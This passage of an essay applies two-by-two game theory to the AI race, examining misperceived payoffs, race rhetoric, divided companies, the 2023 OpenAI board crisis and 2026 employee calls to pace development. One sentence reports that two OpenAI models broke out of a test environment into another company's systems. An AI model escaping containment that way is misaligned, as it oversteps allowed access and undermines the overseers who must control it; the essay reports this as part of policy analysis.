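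In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. In 1961, American officials learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, while the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The four cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they don't test it, because the researchers picked them to illustrate a model they already had.

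In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about close races. They compare AI competition to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run if the opponent has all ten miles to go, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI might have "momentum", meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the last. But momentum gives a clear leader the most reason to race and level competitors the least.

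The two arguments are compatible, because the states in Emery-Xu's model can choose how safely to race but can't end the race. When competitors are nearly even, an agreement is most valuable and failing to reach one is most dangerous. An AI company that shows its rivals it has almost caught up could therefore encourage a truce or a much more reckless race, depending on whether a truce is possible.

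### Mistaken beliefs about what rivals want

Players can also be wrong about the payoffs without being uncertain. During the Cold War, the psychologist Scott Plous argued that the superpowers had confidently misread each other. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) used survey data from the United States Senate and from people who stood in for Soviet political elites, along with a review of both countries' political declarations. He concluded that the nuclear arms race might be a "perceptual dilemma", in which the two sides have different and incorrect pictures of the payoffs, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In his account, both superpowers liked mutual disarmament best, but each thought that the other would most like to be the only one with weapons.

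Two AI companies could both have the payoffs of a stag hunt while each mistakenly thinks the other has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each would expect its rival to race whatever happens, so each would race. Each would then see the other racing, as it expected, so their behaviour would not correct the mistake. An outside observer who watched only that behaviour would probably call it a prisoner's dilemma too.

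Plous's evidence has weaknesses. Politicians have reason to say in a survey that they prefer peace, whatever they actually want, and the people who stood in for Soviet leaders may not think like them. Plous returned to the question in *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), subtitled "Prisoner's Dilemma or Perceptual Dilemma?"

A later experiment, reported in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987), suggests a way to tell a perceptual dilemma from a prisoner's dilemma. It compared a strategy of matching the other player's choices with a version that began with unconditional cooperation. In theory, the cooperative opening should help more in a perceptual dilemma, because it can correct a false belief about what a player wants but doesn't remove a real temptation to race alone. If one AI company slowed down for a while and its rivals followed, that would suggest that mistrust had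 been a large part of the problem, though the test could be expensive for the company that tried it.

People may also be prone to this mistake. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attributes part of the appeal of the AI arms race idea to "zero-sum bias", a tendency to see situations as more competitive than they are. But people can also trust a rival too much, as Britain did in 1935. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) warned that leaders can also misjudge the danger, seeing policies as safe "when they actually were very dangerous".

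### Whether companies and governments misjudge racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that supporters of racing have misjudged the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* begins with a prisoner's dilemma that represents the supporters' view and then changes two of its payoffs.

| | Racing alone (T) | Mutual restraint (R) | Mutual racing (P) | Restraint alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
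| After counting more of the risks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After lowering the value of winning | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the value of mutual racing because they think its supporters rely too much on technical alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Alignment addresses the risk that an AI with the wrong goals takes control. It wouldn't stop someone from misusing an obedient AI, a frightened state from attacking before its rival finishes, repeated disruptions from wearing down society, or people from gradually handing power to machines. Many remedies for these problems are laws and agreements, which take time.

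Racing would also make alignment harder. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research also tries to detect when a system is becoming too dangerous, which is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the value of winning because the first AGI may not provide the "decisive strategic advantage" that supporters of racing often assume, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They argue that dominance may require being many steps ahead rather than one, and that such a lead is hard to keep. Rivals can steal a model, copy some of its abilities by training on its outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. AI that rapidly improves itself might open up a larger lead, but it would also make it harder for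 anyone to stay in control of the result.

The first change keeps the payoffs in the same order, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The second makes racing alone only as good as mutual restraint. Racing is then still better than holding back if the rival races, and no worse if the rival holds back, so a player with even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back should still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer dominant after this change, which is true only of strict dominance.

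Their arguments seem to support a bigger change. They count the extra risks only when both players race, but many of those risks would also threaten a player that raced alone. If that lowered T from 3 to 2.5, the game would be a stag hunt, and a player should hold back if it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would too. They also argue that a player can influence what its rival does, so it shouldn't assume the rival will inevitably race. They take no position on whether a player should race against a rival that is certain to race.

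The case against a decisive advantage is mainly about countries and military power. For companies, the ease of copying a leader makes second place more valuable, which lowers g.

### What survives the uncertainty

Game theorists can build uncertainty about payoffs into two-by-two games, so that uncertainty isn't a reason to abandon them. Baliga and Sjöström's model still has two players with two actions each, but adds probabilities for what each player might want.

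In RAND's model, a company that cares only about its average payoff can replace an unknown c with its average value. Suppose the company thinks c is equally likely to be 0.5, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma, or 5.5, which would make it a stag hunt. The average is 3, so the company can hold back if it is more than 53 percent sure that its rival will too, without finding out which game it is in.

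The averages can still be unreliable. Of two companies looking at the same evidence, one might put the average danger at 3 and the other at 1. The company with the lower average would then race whatever the other did. Writing down probabilities makes that disagreement easier to find, but doesn't settle it.

Some conclusions need very little information about the payoffs. Mutual restraint is better than mutual racing in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, so anyone who rules out deadlock can be confident that both companies would gain if they could stop together. Holding back alone is worse than racing alongside a rival in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so a company that can't tell which of those two games it is in still knows not to stop if it is sure that its rival won't.

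A regulator can set an effective penalty without estimating the probability of disaster. In RAND's example, a penalty above 1.6 outweighs g regardless of how large the shared cost is or how much of it comes from the second racer, so it would also work in the chicken game above. The regulator would still need to estimate the value of being first and how much speed helps. Those are hard to estimate too, but regulators have more experience with the value of a commercial lead than with the odds of an unprecedented catastrophe.

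## The objection that talk of a race helps to create one

Other critics think people can change the payoffs by talking about them, whereas the objection about uncertainty treats payoffs as facts that companies know poorly. If a company head, a senator or a game theorist describes AI development as a race, listeners may expect more racing, value first place more highly or support policies that reward speed. The description would then be more accurate than when the speaker first gave it.

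The objection holds only if talk of a race makes someone move faster than they would have after hearing a different description of the same facts. Showing that the talk is inaccurate doesn't prove this, because an inaccurate description does no harm if nobody acts on it. Accurate talk of a race can also speed it up.

### Three routes from talk to speed

In RAND's model, with A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 2, the gain from accelerating (g) is 1.6 and the game is a stag hunt. A company should hold back if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too. If both companies are 85 percent sure, both hold back. Talk of a race could stop them from holding back in three ways.

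| Route | Example of a change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations about rivals | Each company's confidence in the other falls from 85 to 75 percent | The game is still a stag hunt, but both race |
| Prestige attached to being first | The value of being first (A) rises from 10 to 12.5 | g rises to 2.1 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma |
| Political support for speed | The government gives any company that accelerates help worth 0.5 | T rises above R and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma |

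If talk of a race has changed only what each company expects the other to do, reassurance can undo the harm, because both companies still prefer mutual restraint. But once prestige or government help has made racing the dominant strategy, even a company that fully trusts its rival will race.

The effect of talk also depends on the starting value of c. None of the three changes would start a race at c = 8, and at c = 1.5 the companies race even without any talk.

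### The case against race talk

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, made an early version of the objection. They considered the dangers of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including weaker safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. They argued that race talk could do harm, but did not measure whether it had. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. But they accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

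Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

The evidence comes mainly from Chinese policy. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. The country's leaders hadn't made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. The government was mostly trying to spread AI through the economy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's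 co-authors, adds that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would require.

This evidence is good but incomplete. A government could leave a secret programme out of its published plans, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Chinese companies spend much less than American ones, but that could be because they have less money and fewer advanced chips. Rendall and his co-authors write, more cautiously, that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public, but might feel compelled to try if the race narrative takes hold.

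Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's critique is consistent with a real race between companies. They think American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as a justification.

Belief in a Chinese competitor could still make mutual restraint harder for American companies. In RAND's model, both players incur the shared cost c as soon as either accelerates. Suppose the same is true with three players, and two American companies believe that a Chinese developer will accelerate whatever they do. They then expect to incur c anyway, so c no longer gives them a reason to hold back. Both race because only g still affects their choice.

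In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the website Lawfare, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition isn't a race because it has no finish line. A leader's discoveries also spread quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has also accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' outputs and train their own models on them.

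Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have stayed ahead of imitators for decades, because factories and practical know-how are harder to copy than ideas. But if AI is easier to copy, so that B in the example above is 6 rather than 2, g halves to 0.8.

All this is evidence that race talk is inaccurate. Arbel and Tokson argue that it also causes racing. They suggest that the race metaphor may be a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. In their account, one country invests more in AI because it thinks it is in a race. The other sees the investment as a threat and responds, and each then takes the other's spending as proof that the race was real. Scholars of international relations call this kind of spiral a security dilemma.

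The spiral is plausible, but it could happen without the word "race". Chinese officials who saw Americans building enormous data centres might respond the same way even if every American politician described the centres as an investment in medical research. Arbel and Tokson would need to show that the talk caused some of the building, but their examples mostly show politicians citing the race to justify policies they may have wanted anyway.

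### People racing and having a reason to race

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, separates two questions that people conflate when they talk of a race: whether people are going fast, and whether going fast is in their interest. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she used three small games to show why the answers can differ.

In her arms race, a player who builds weapons loses 1, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other, so building is the dominant strategy. In her "suicide race", everyone loses 10 if anyone builds, so building is pointless whatever the other player does. In the third game, which lies between these two, there is a 50 percent chance that everyone loses 10 if anyone builds. Otherwise, the payoffs are those of the arms race.

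| | Arms race | 50 percent chance of doom | Suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build alone (T) | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Neither builds (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build (P) | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Hold back alone (S) | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With Grace's numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is below 45 percent and a stag hunt when it is between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, each player should hold back even if the other builds. Grace says the numbers are made up, but that even simple models like these make it far from obvious that AI development is an arms race.

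She returned to the distinction in April 2026, in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, with the example of chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the event isn't a chess tournament, so their strategy is a mistake. The title suggests a second image, of rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers.

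The distinction matters to Grace because people use the race to justify both imposing large risks on others and giving up on coordination with rivals who supposedly won't change course. Both justifications hold only if racing is in the rivals' interest. The fact that they are racing isn't enough, because a mistaken belief could keep everyone racing, much as Plous thought it had in his "perceptual dilemma" between the superpowers.

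The chess analogy works only up to a point, though. A chess player at a checkers event should switch to checkers whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, one company's mistaken decision to race gives its rival a real incentive to race too, because restraint alone is the rival's worst outcome. Grace's 2022 essay allows for this, saying that holding back alone may not make sense against an opponent who is racing by mistake, but that holding back and talking to the opponent might.

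### Prestige and politics

There isn't much evidence for the prestige route. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher quoted by Transformer, says that achieving AGI is a "heroic narrative" in the United States and that he rarely finds anything similar in China. In a 2023 article for Time, Grace pointed out that whether Meta beats Microsoft may hardly matter to most people but could matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. She worried that talk of an arms race strengthens the idea that they have to pursue those interests.

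Race talk can also raise the value of first place by promising power instead of glory. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes hundreds of billions of dollars of planned investment to the belief that whoever builds AGI first will gain a lasting advantage. That belief probably influences some investors, but they also expect to sell AI products, and the total doesn't show how much they would have spent for those sales alone.

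The political route is much better documented. Transformer traces the use of China as an argument against regulation to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the government's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. Politicians of both parties have adopted the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating China.

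Lobbyists' spending on arguments about an AI race suggests that they expected those arguments to work, but it doesn't show that they did. Some politicians would probably have opposed the rules anyway, and may have cited China because it was a convenient reason.

The companies may now find the argument hard to withdraw. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. President Trump replied the next day that the United States had to keep its lead over China. He said "Whoever wins with AI wins", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Trump might have held that view even if no company had ever mentioned China, but several had spent years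 telling Washington much the same thing.

Race talk in one country can also weaken the case for caution in another. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. This is a single remark, but it describes the effect one would expect if the objection is right.

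### The same game under two names

The psychologists Liberman, Samuels and Ross tested in *The Name of the Game* (2004) whether a game's name alone can change how people play. They had American students at Stanford and Israeli pilots play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. They told half of each group that it was the "Wall Street Game" and the other half that it was the "Community Game", using Hebrew names for the pilots, and kept the payoffs the same.

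About two-thirds of the students cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one-third in the Wall Street Game. The name also affected cooperation over the whole game. Before the experiment, people who knew the players predicted how they would behave. Players with a reputation for cooperating were no more cooperative than the others, and the name made far more difference than the predictors had expected.

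The name might have changed what players wanted, by making them feel generous or competitive, or it might have changed what they expected the other player to do. In *Social Framing Effects: Preferences or Beliefs?* (2012), Tore Ellingsen and three co-authors reported an experiment designed to separate these explanations. They called a prisoner's dilemma either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game" and again found more cooperation under the first name.

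Ellingsen and his co-authors then changed the rules. In one version, only one of the two players controlled their own action. In another, the players moved in turn, so the second player knew what the first had done. The effect of the name disappeared in both versions. If the word "community" had made people want to cooperate, it should have done so here too, so the researchers concluded that names mainly change people's beliefs about one another.

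This is probably because many players care about more than the money. If they cared only about money, their beliefs about the other player shouldn't matter in a prisoner's dilemma. Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White (2004), in *Friend or Foe?*, used two seasons of an American television game show to study people who like to cooperate with cooperative partners but would rather punish the rest. For two such people, a game whose money payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma is really a stag hunt, in which each cooperates if they expect the other to. A name that both have heard helps them guess what the other will do.

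### From students to AI companies

The experiments therefore support the idea that talk of a race can help create one by changing what players expect of each other, but only for players who would hold back if they trusted each other. A company that cares only about profit and faces a true prisoner's dilemma should race whatever the competition is called. The experiments don't test whether such talk also works through prestige or political support.

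Companies also know much more about each other than the students did, who had little besides the game's name to help them guess what a stranger would do. AI companies have spent years watching their rivals release models, hire staff and keep or break promises, and with billions of dollars at stake they can pay people to study the competition, so a name should matter less to them. The game show suggests that beliefs about a partner still matter when people play for larger sums, but every contestant played a game with the same name, so it can't show whether the name matters too.

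In another respect, companies may be easier to influence than the students. The students could read the exact payoffs, but nobody can look up the value of being first to AGI or the chance of a disaster. A company has to guess these numbers, and although higher stakes give it a reason to guess carefully, it may still base some of its guesses on how everyone around it talks.

Ellingsen's turn-taking game suggests that race talk would most influence companies' guesses about choices they can't see, such as how long a rival is testing an unreleased model. If a game's name stops mattering once a player can see what the other has done, race talk should have little effect on how companies respond to choices they can observe, such as a rival's product launch. Better ways of checking on rivals would then reduce the effect of race talk, even if the talk continued.

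The hardest difference to overcome is that the experimenters assigned the names at random, while people outside the laboratory choose their own words. A company that already intends to race has good reason to say there is a race, so race talk and racing would be correlated even if the talk had no effect.

### The reply that the rivalry is real

Defenders of two-by-two models can reply that AI companies would compete even if nobody called it a race. They want the same customers, the same few researchers and much of the same investment. A company whose model falls behind can lose all three.

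The critics largely accept that AI companies would compete even without talk of a race. In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned the competition for researchers. Arbel and Tokson expect that normal competitive pressure would continue and companies would still develop AI quickly, but would take more time over testing and safeguards.

The disagreement is about how much talk adds to a rivalry that already exists. In the example at the start of this section, c is 2. If commercial rivalry alone puts g at 1.6, race talk that adds 0.5 raises g above c and turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If commercial rivalry already puts g at 2.5, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma even without race talk, and gentler language won't change that. Nobody has measured g well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

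The reply is strongest against critics who hope that better language could replace rules or agreements. It is weaker against the political route, because fear of a foreign rival explains why a government would reject safety rules that bind every company equally, and commercial rivalry by itself doesn't.

### Telling a cause from a report

Researchers could look for several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | If talk is a cause | If talk is only a report |
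|---|---|---|
| Timing | Companies speed up after race talk spreads, with no other change in competition | Race talk spreads after rivals have already sped up |
| Similar markets where people talk differently | Companies race harder where race talk is common | Companies race equally hard |
| A false belief about a rival comes to light | Companies slow down | Companies carry on |
| Internal records | Managers cut safety work because of a race that sales and hiring don't explain | Managers refer to customers, staff and revenue |

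The limited evidence on whether the talk came before the race is mixed. Transformer dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, so the talk began partly as a description of real events. But Transformer also cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

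Comparing the United States with China also doesn't show whether talk of a race helps to create one. Chinese companies hear less about a race to AGI and spend less on building it, but the shortage of advanced chips could explain the lower spending.

Correcting a false belief is a better test, but the Cold War example is discouraging. American officials learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union was far behind in intercontinental missiles, not far ahead, yet the United States still built hundreds more of its own. Fear of falling behind may never have been the main cause, or it may already have created enough political support for the missile programme to continue after the fear had gone. This test can therefore miss the effect of talk on political support, even when that effect is large.

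Experiments could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could give legislators, investors or AI company staff the same facts about a rival, but describe the situation as a race to only half of them, chosen at random. They could then ask everyone whether they would support a delay for safety testing, what they expect the rival to do and how much they think being first is worth. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether the word "race" had changed people's beliefs about the rival, their beliefs about the value of winning or their support for a delay.

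## The objection that a company is not one decision-maker

A two-by-two game model treats each company as a single decision-maker with one payoff for each outcome. Critics object that researchers, sales staff, executives and directors want different things and have different powers, so a company's actions may not follow from any one set of payoffs. For example, talk of a race could affect a company's sales staff and its safety researchers quite differently, and a payoff table can't represent that difference.

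The objection matters only if disagreements within the company change what it does. If everyone who could win the argument would choose to race, the two-by-two table still gives the right prediction.

### Three explanations of one decision

The political scientist Graham Allison made a famous version of this objection about governments. In 1962, the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba and the United States blockaded the island. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) noticed that nearly everyone explained such actions by looking for a goal that would make them reasonable. This assumes that a country has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's consequences.

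Allison thought that treating a government as one decision-maker was a useful shorthand for many purposes, but that it hides the fact that a government is "a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors". He compared foreign policy to a chess game in which an observer sees only the moves on a screen. The observer would assume that one person was playing to win. But several organisations might each be moving their own pieces by a fixed routine, or several players with different aims might be bargaining over every move. Black might then move its rook in a way that loses a knight and gains the team nothing, because the move makes the rook more important.

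Allison's three models give different explanations of why an AI company might delay a new product.

| Model | Why the company delays | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rational policy | Delay is worth more than release, given what the rival will probably do | New information about the payoffs or the rival |
| Organisational process | A required test isn't finished, or its result is above a fixed limit | A new routine |
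| Bureaucratic politics | The head of safety wins an argument with the head of sales | A change in who takes part or how much power they have |

OpenAI's safety policy contains a routine of this kind, a pledge to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until the company has better controls. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought this might have crossed the critical threshold, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed that it had. Even with a routine, someone has to decide whether it applies, and that can be the most important judgement.

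Routines can also make a company slow to respond to its rival. In a stag hunt, a company that sticks to its launch calendar and testing schedule may keep racing for months after its rival has stopped, even though it would do better to hold back.

Bargaining within a company can produce decisions that nobody wanted. Suppose the head of safety asks for a three-month delay, but the head of sales has promised customers a launch in June. They might agree to launch in June for a few customers, with half the tests finished. It would be hard to identify a goal behind this decision, because it satisfies neither the customers nor the safety team.

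Allison's other example was from the 1960s, when the Soviet Union was building an expensive missile defence system while apparently trying to improve relations with the United States. He pointed out that this is puzzling only if we assume that one decision-maker chose both policies.

OpenAI's statements and actions also seemed to conflict in September 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Two days later, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). A New York legislator also accused the company of trying to weaken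 or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

Mixed behaviour alone doesn't show that a company is divided. Allison's bargaining model explains such behaviour easily, since scientists, managers and lobbyists may have different aims. But a single decision-maker could behave the same way if it wanted credit for caution without the drawbacks, or if it would slow down only when its rivals did.

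Having three models also makes it easier to explain any decision after the event, which is a weakness if they don't help predict the next one. Historians have doubted how well the models work even for the missile crisis. Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the 1999 edition of Allison's book did not explain the crisis and left some of the original's conceptual problems unresolved.

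### When majority choice goes in a circle

A company may have no consistent ranking of its options even if everyone in it does. Suppose three equally powerful groups run an AI company that can slow down, match its rival's pace or race ahead.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Slow | Match | Race |
| Sales staff | Match | Race | Slow |
| Strategists | Race | Slow | Match |

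Two of the three groups prefer slowing to matching (researchers and strategists), two prefer matching to racing (researchers and sales staff), and two prefer racing to slowing (sales staff and strategists). The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, a problem that the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. No payoffs can represent this company's preferences, because the payoff for slowing would have to be both higher and lower than the payoff for racing.

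The result depends on the order in which the company compares its options. Slowing beats matching, matching beats racing, and racing beats slowing. If the company compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. A rival that saw the company slow down in spring and race in autumn might think the company's payoffs had changed, even though only the order of the comparisons was different.

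The strategists have the unusual ranking, since they prefer both extremes to the middle. They may believe that the most responsible company should get to powerful AI first. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said its staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible. Someone who believed this would rank racing first. If the company couldn't lead, they might prefer it to slow down and focus on safety research, because matching its rival would put more pressure on everyone without giving the company control over the result.

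A finance director could have the same ranking for a commercial reason. If the winner will take nearly all the profits, matching costs almost as much as racing but earns very little, while slowing at least saves money.

The circle depends on having a group like the strategists, who prefer slowing to matching. If they preferred matching to slowing, matching would beat both other options. Circles can't arise when everyone has a favourite speed and likes other speeds less the further they are from it. Even if each group were equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, only one case in 18 would produce a circle.

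Majority preferences cannot form a cycle when there are only two actions. Suppose researchers would hold back if they were 60 percent sure that the rival would too, while strategists would need to be 80 percent sure and sales staff 95 percent. If the groups agree on how likely the rival is to hold back and decide by majority vote, the company holds back when that likelihood is above 80 percent, just as it would if the strategists ran it alone. A two-by-two game can therefore describe some divided companies well, provided the company has only two options and everyone knows who gets a say.

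### Five days at OpenAI

Events in November 2023 showed that even people inside OpenAI didn't know who had the final say. Formally, the board of its nonprofit parent had it. On 17 November the board voted 4–0 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, according to testimony that Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the company but had no seat on the board.

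The directors' main complaint was Altman's conduct. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Helen Toner, one of the four who voted, described a pattern involving his honesty and resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Altman denied at the trial that he was dishonest.

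Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and 745 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. The board brought Altman back five days after firing him. Sutskever testified that he had changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy the company.

The episode fits the objection because OpenAI made two opposite decisions in five days, while its technology, its rivals and the dangers of AI hardly changed. No single set of payoffs would have predicted both. The board had the legal power to decide, but the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them. The final terms also look like the result of bargaining. Altman got his job back but not, at first, his seat on the board, and he accepted an investigation into his conduct. Toner and another director who had voted against him lost their seats.

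The OpenAI board's reversal also fits the reply that competition makes a divided company act as if it had one aim. The board changed its decision because a company that lost nearly all its staff couldn't compete. Someone who assumed only that OpenAI would do what it needed to stay in business would have predicted the final outcome without knowing anything about the directors. If the board had held firm, much of the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft.

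The crisis is weaker evidence about speed. Sutskever did say in his report that Altman had created an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI, but the board wasn't voting on whether to slow down. The staff also had reasons to support Altman that were unrelated to the pace of research. His removal had put at risk a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which may have mattered to employees who owned shares.

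Internal disputes can also add players to the game, as when a disagreement at OpenAI led Anthropic's founders to quit and start their own company in 2021. Such departures may leave the original company more united. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling extremely powerful AI, soon after Sutskever left in May 2024.

### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of competing companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They warned that capabilities might soon advance too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society might need "the option to buy time". They saw countries as under the same competitive pressure as companies, and they didn't ask any company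 to slow down immediately.

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, and a copy of the list made that day includes 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. Most of the prominent names were researchers, but an account executive and a recruiter also signed, so job titles don't reliably indicate what people want.

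*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes an estimate that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed the statement by that evening, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its AI division. Employees who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree, since some may not have seen the statement or may avoid signing anything in public.

The statement is poor evidence of a conflict between staff and management. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The article's prisoner's dilemma framing treats each company as a single player that would benefit from a joint slowdown but lose by slowing alone, and nothing in the statement contradicts this.

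The comments that signatories added are better evidence of division, because they show that people who all supported building the tools had different preferences and might disagree about using them. One OpenAI employee wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Another opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but wanted a plan in case it was.

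Employees of different companies can also talk to each other, which a table with two separate players leaves out. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In a stag hunt, such knowledge can help each company trust the other to hold back.

Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had used the same approach in a dispute over military AI. Their letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked both companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The letter said the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, a tactic that "only works if none of us know where the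 others stand". This is a clearer case of staff and management wanting different things, because Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

### Leaving, and threatening to leave

Coxon, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years as a researcher, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), he said they cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety.

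In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so his warning is harder to dismiss as marketing.

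Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he said, but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees were more worried. He said companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If Marks is right, a company may race even when its leaders share its researchers' fears, so the race isn't simply a result of careless bosses overruling careful researchers.

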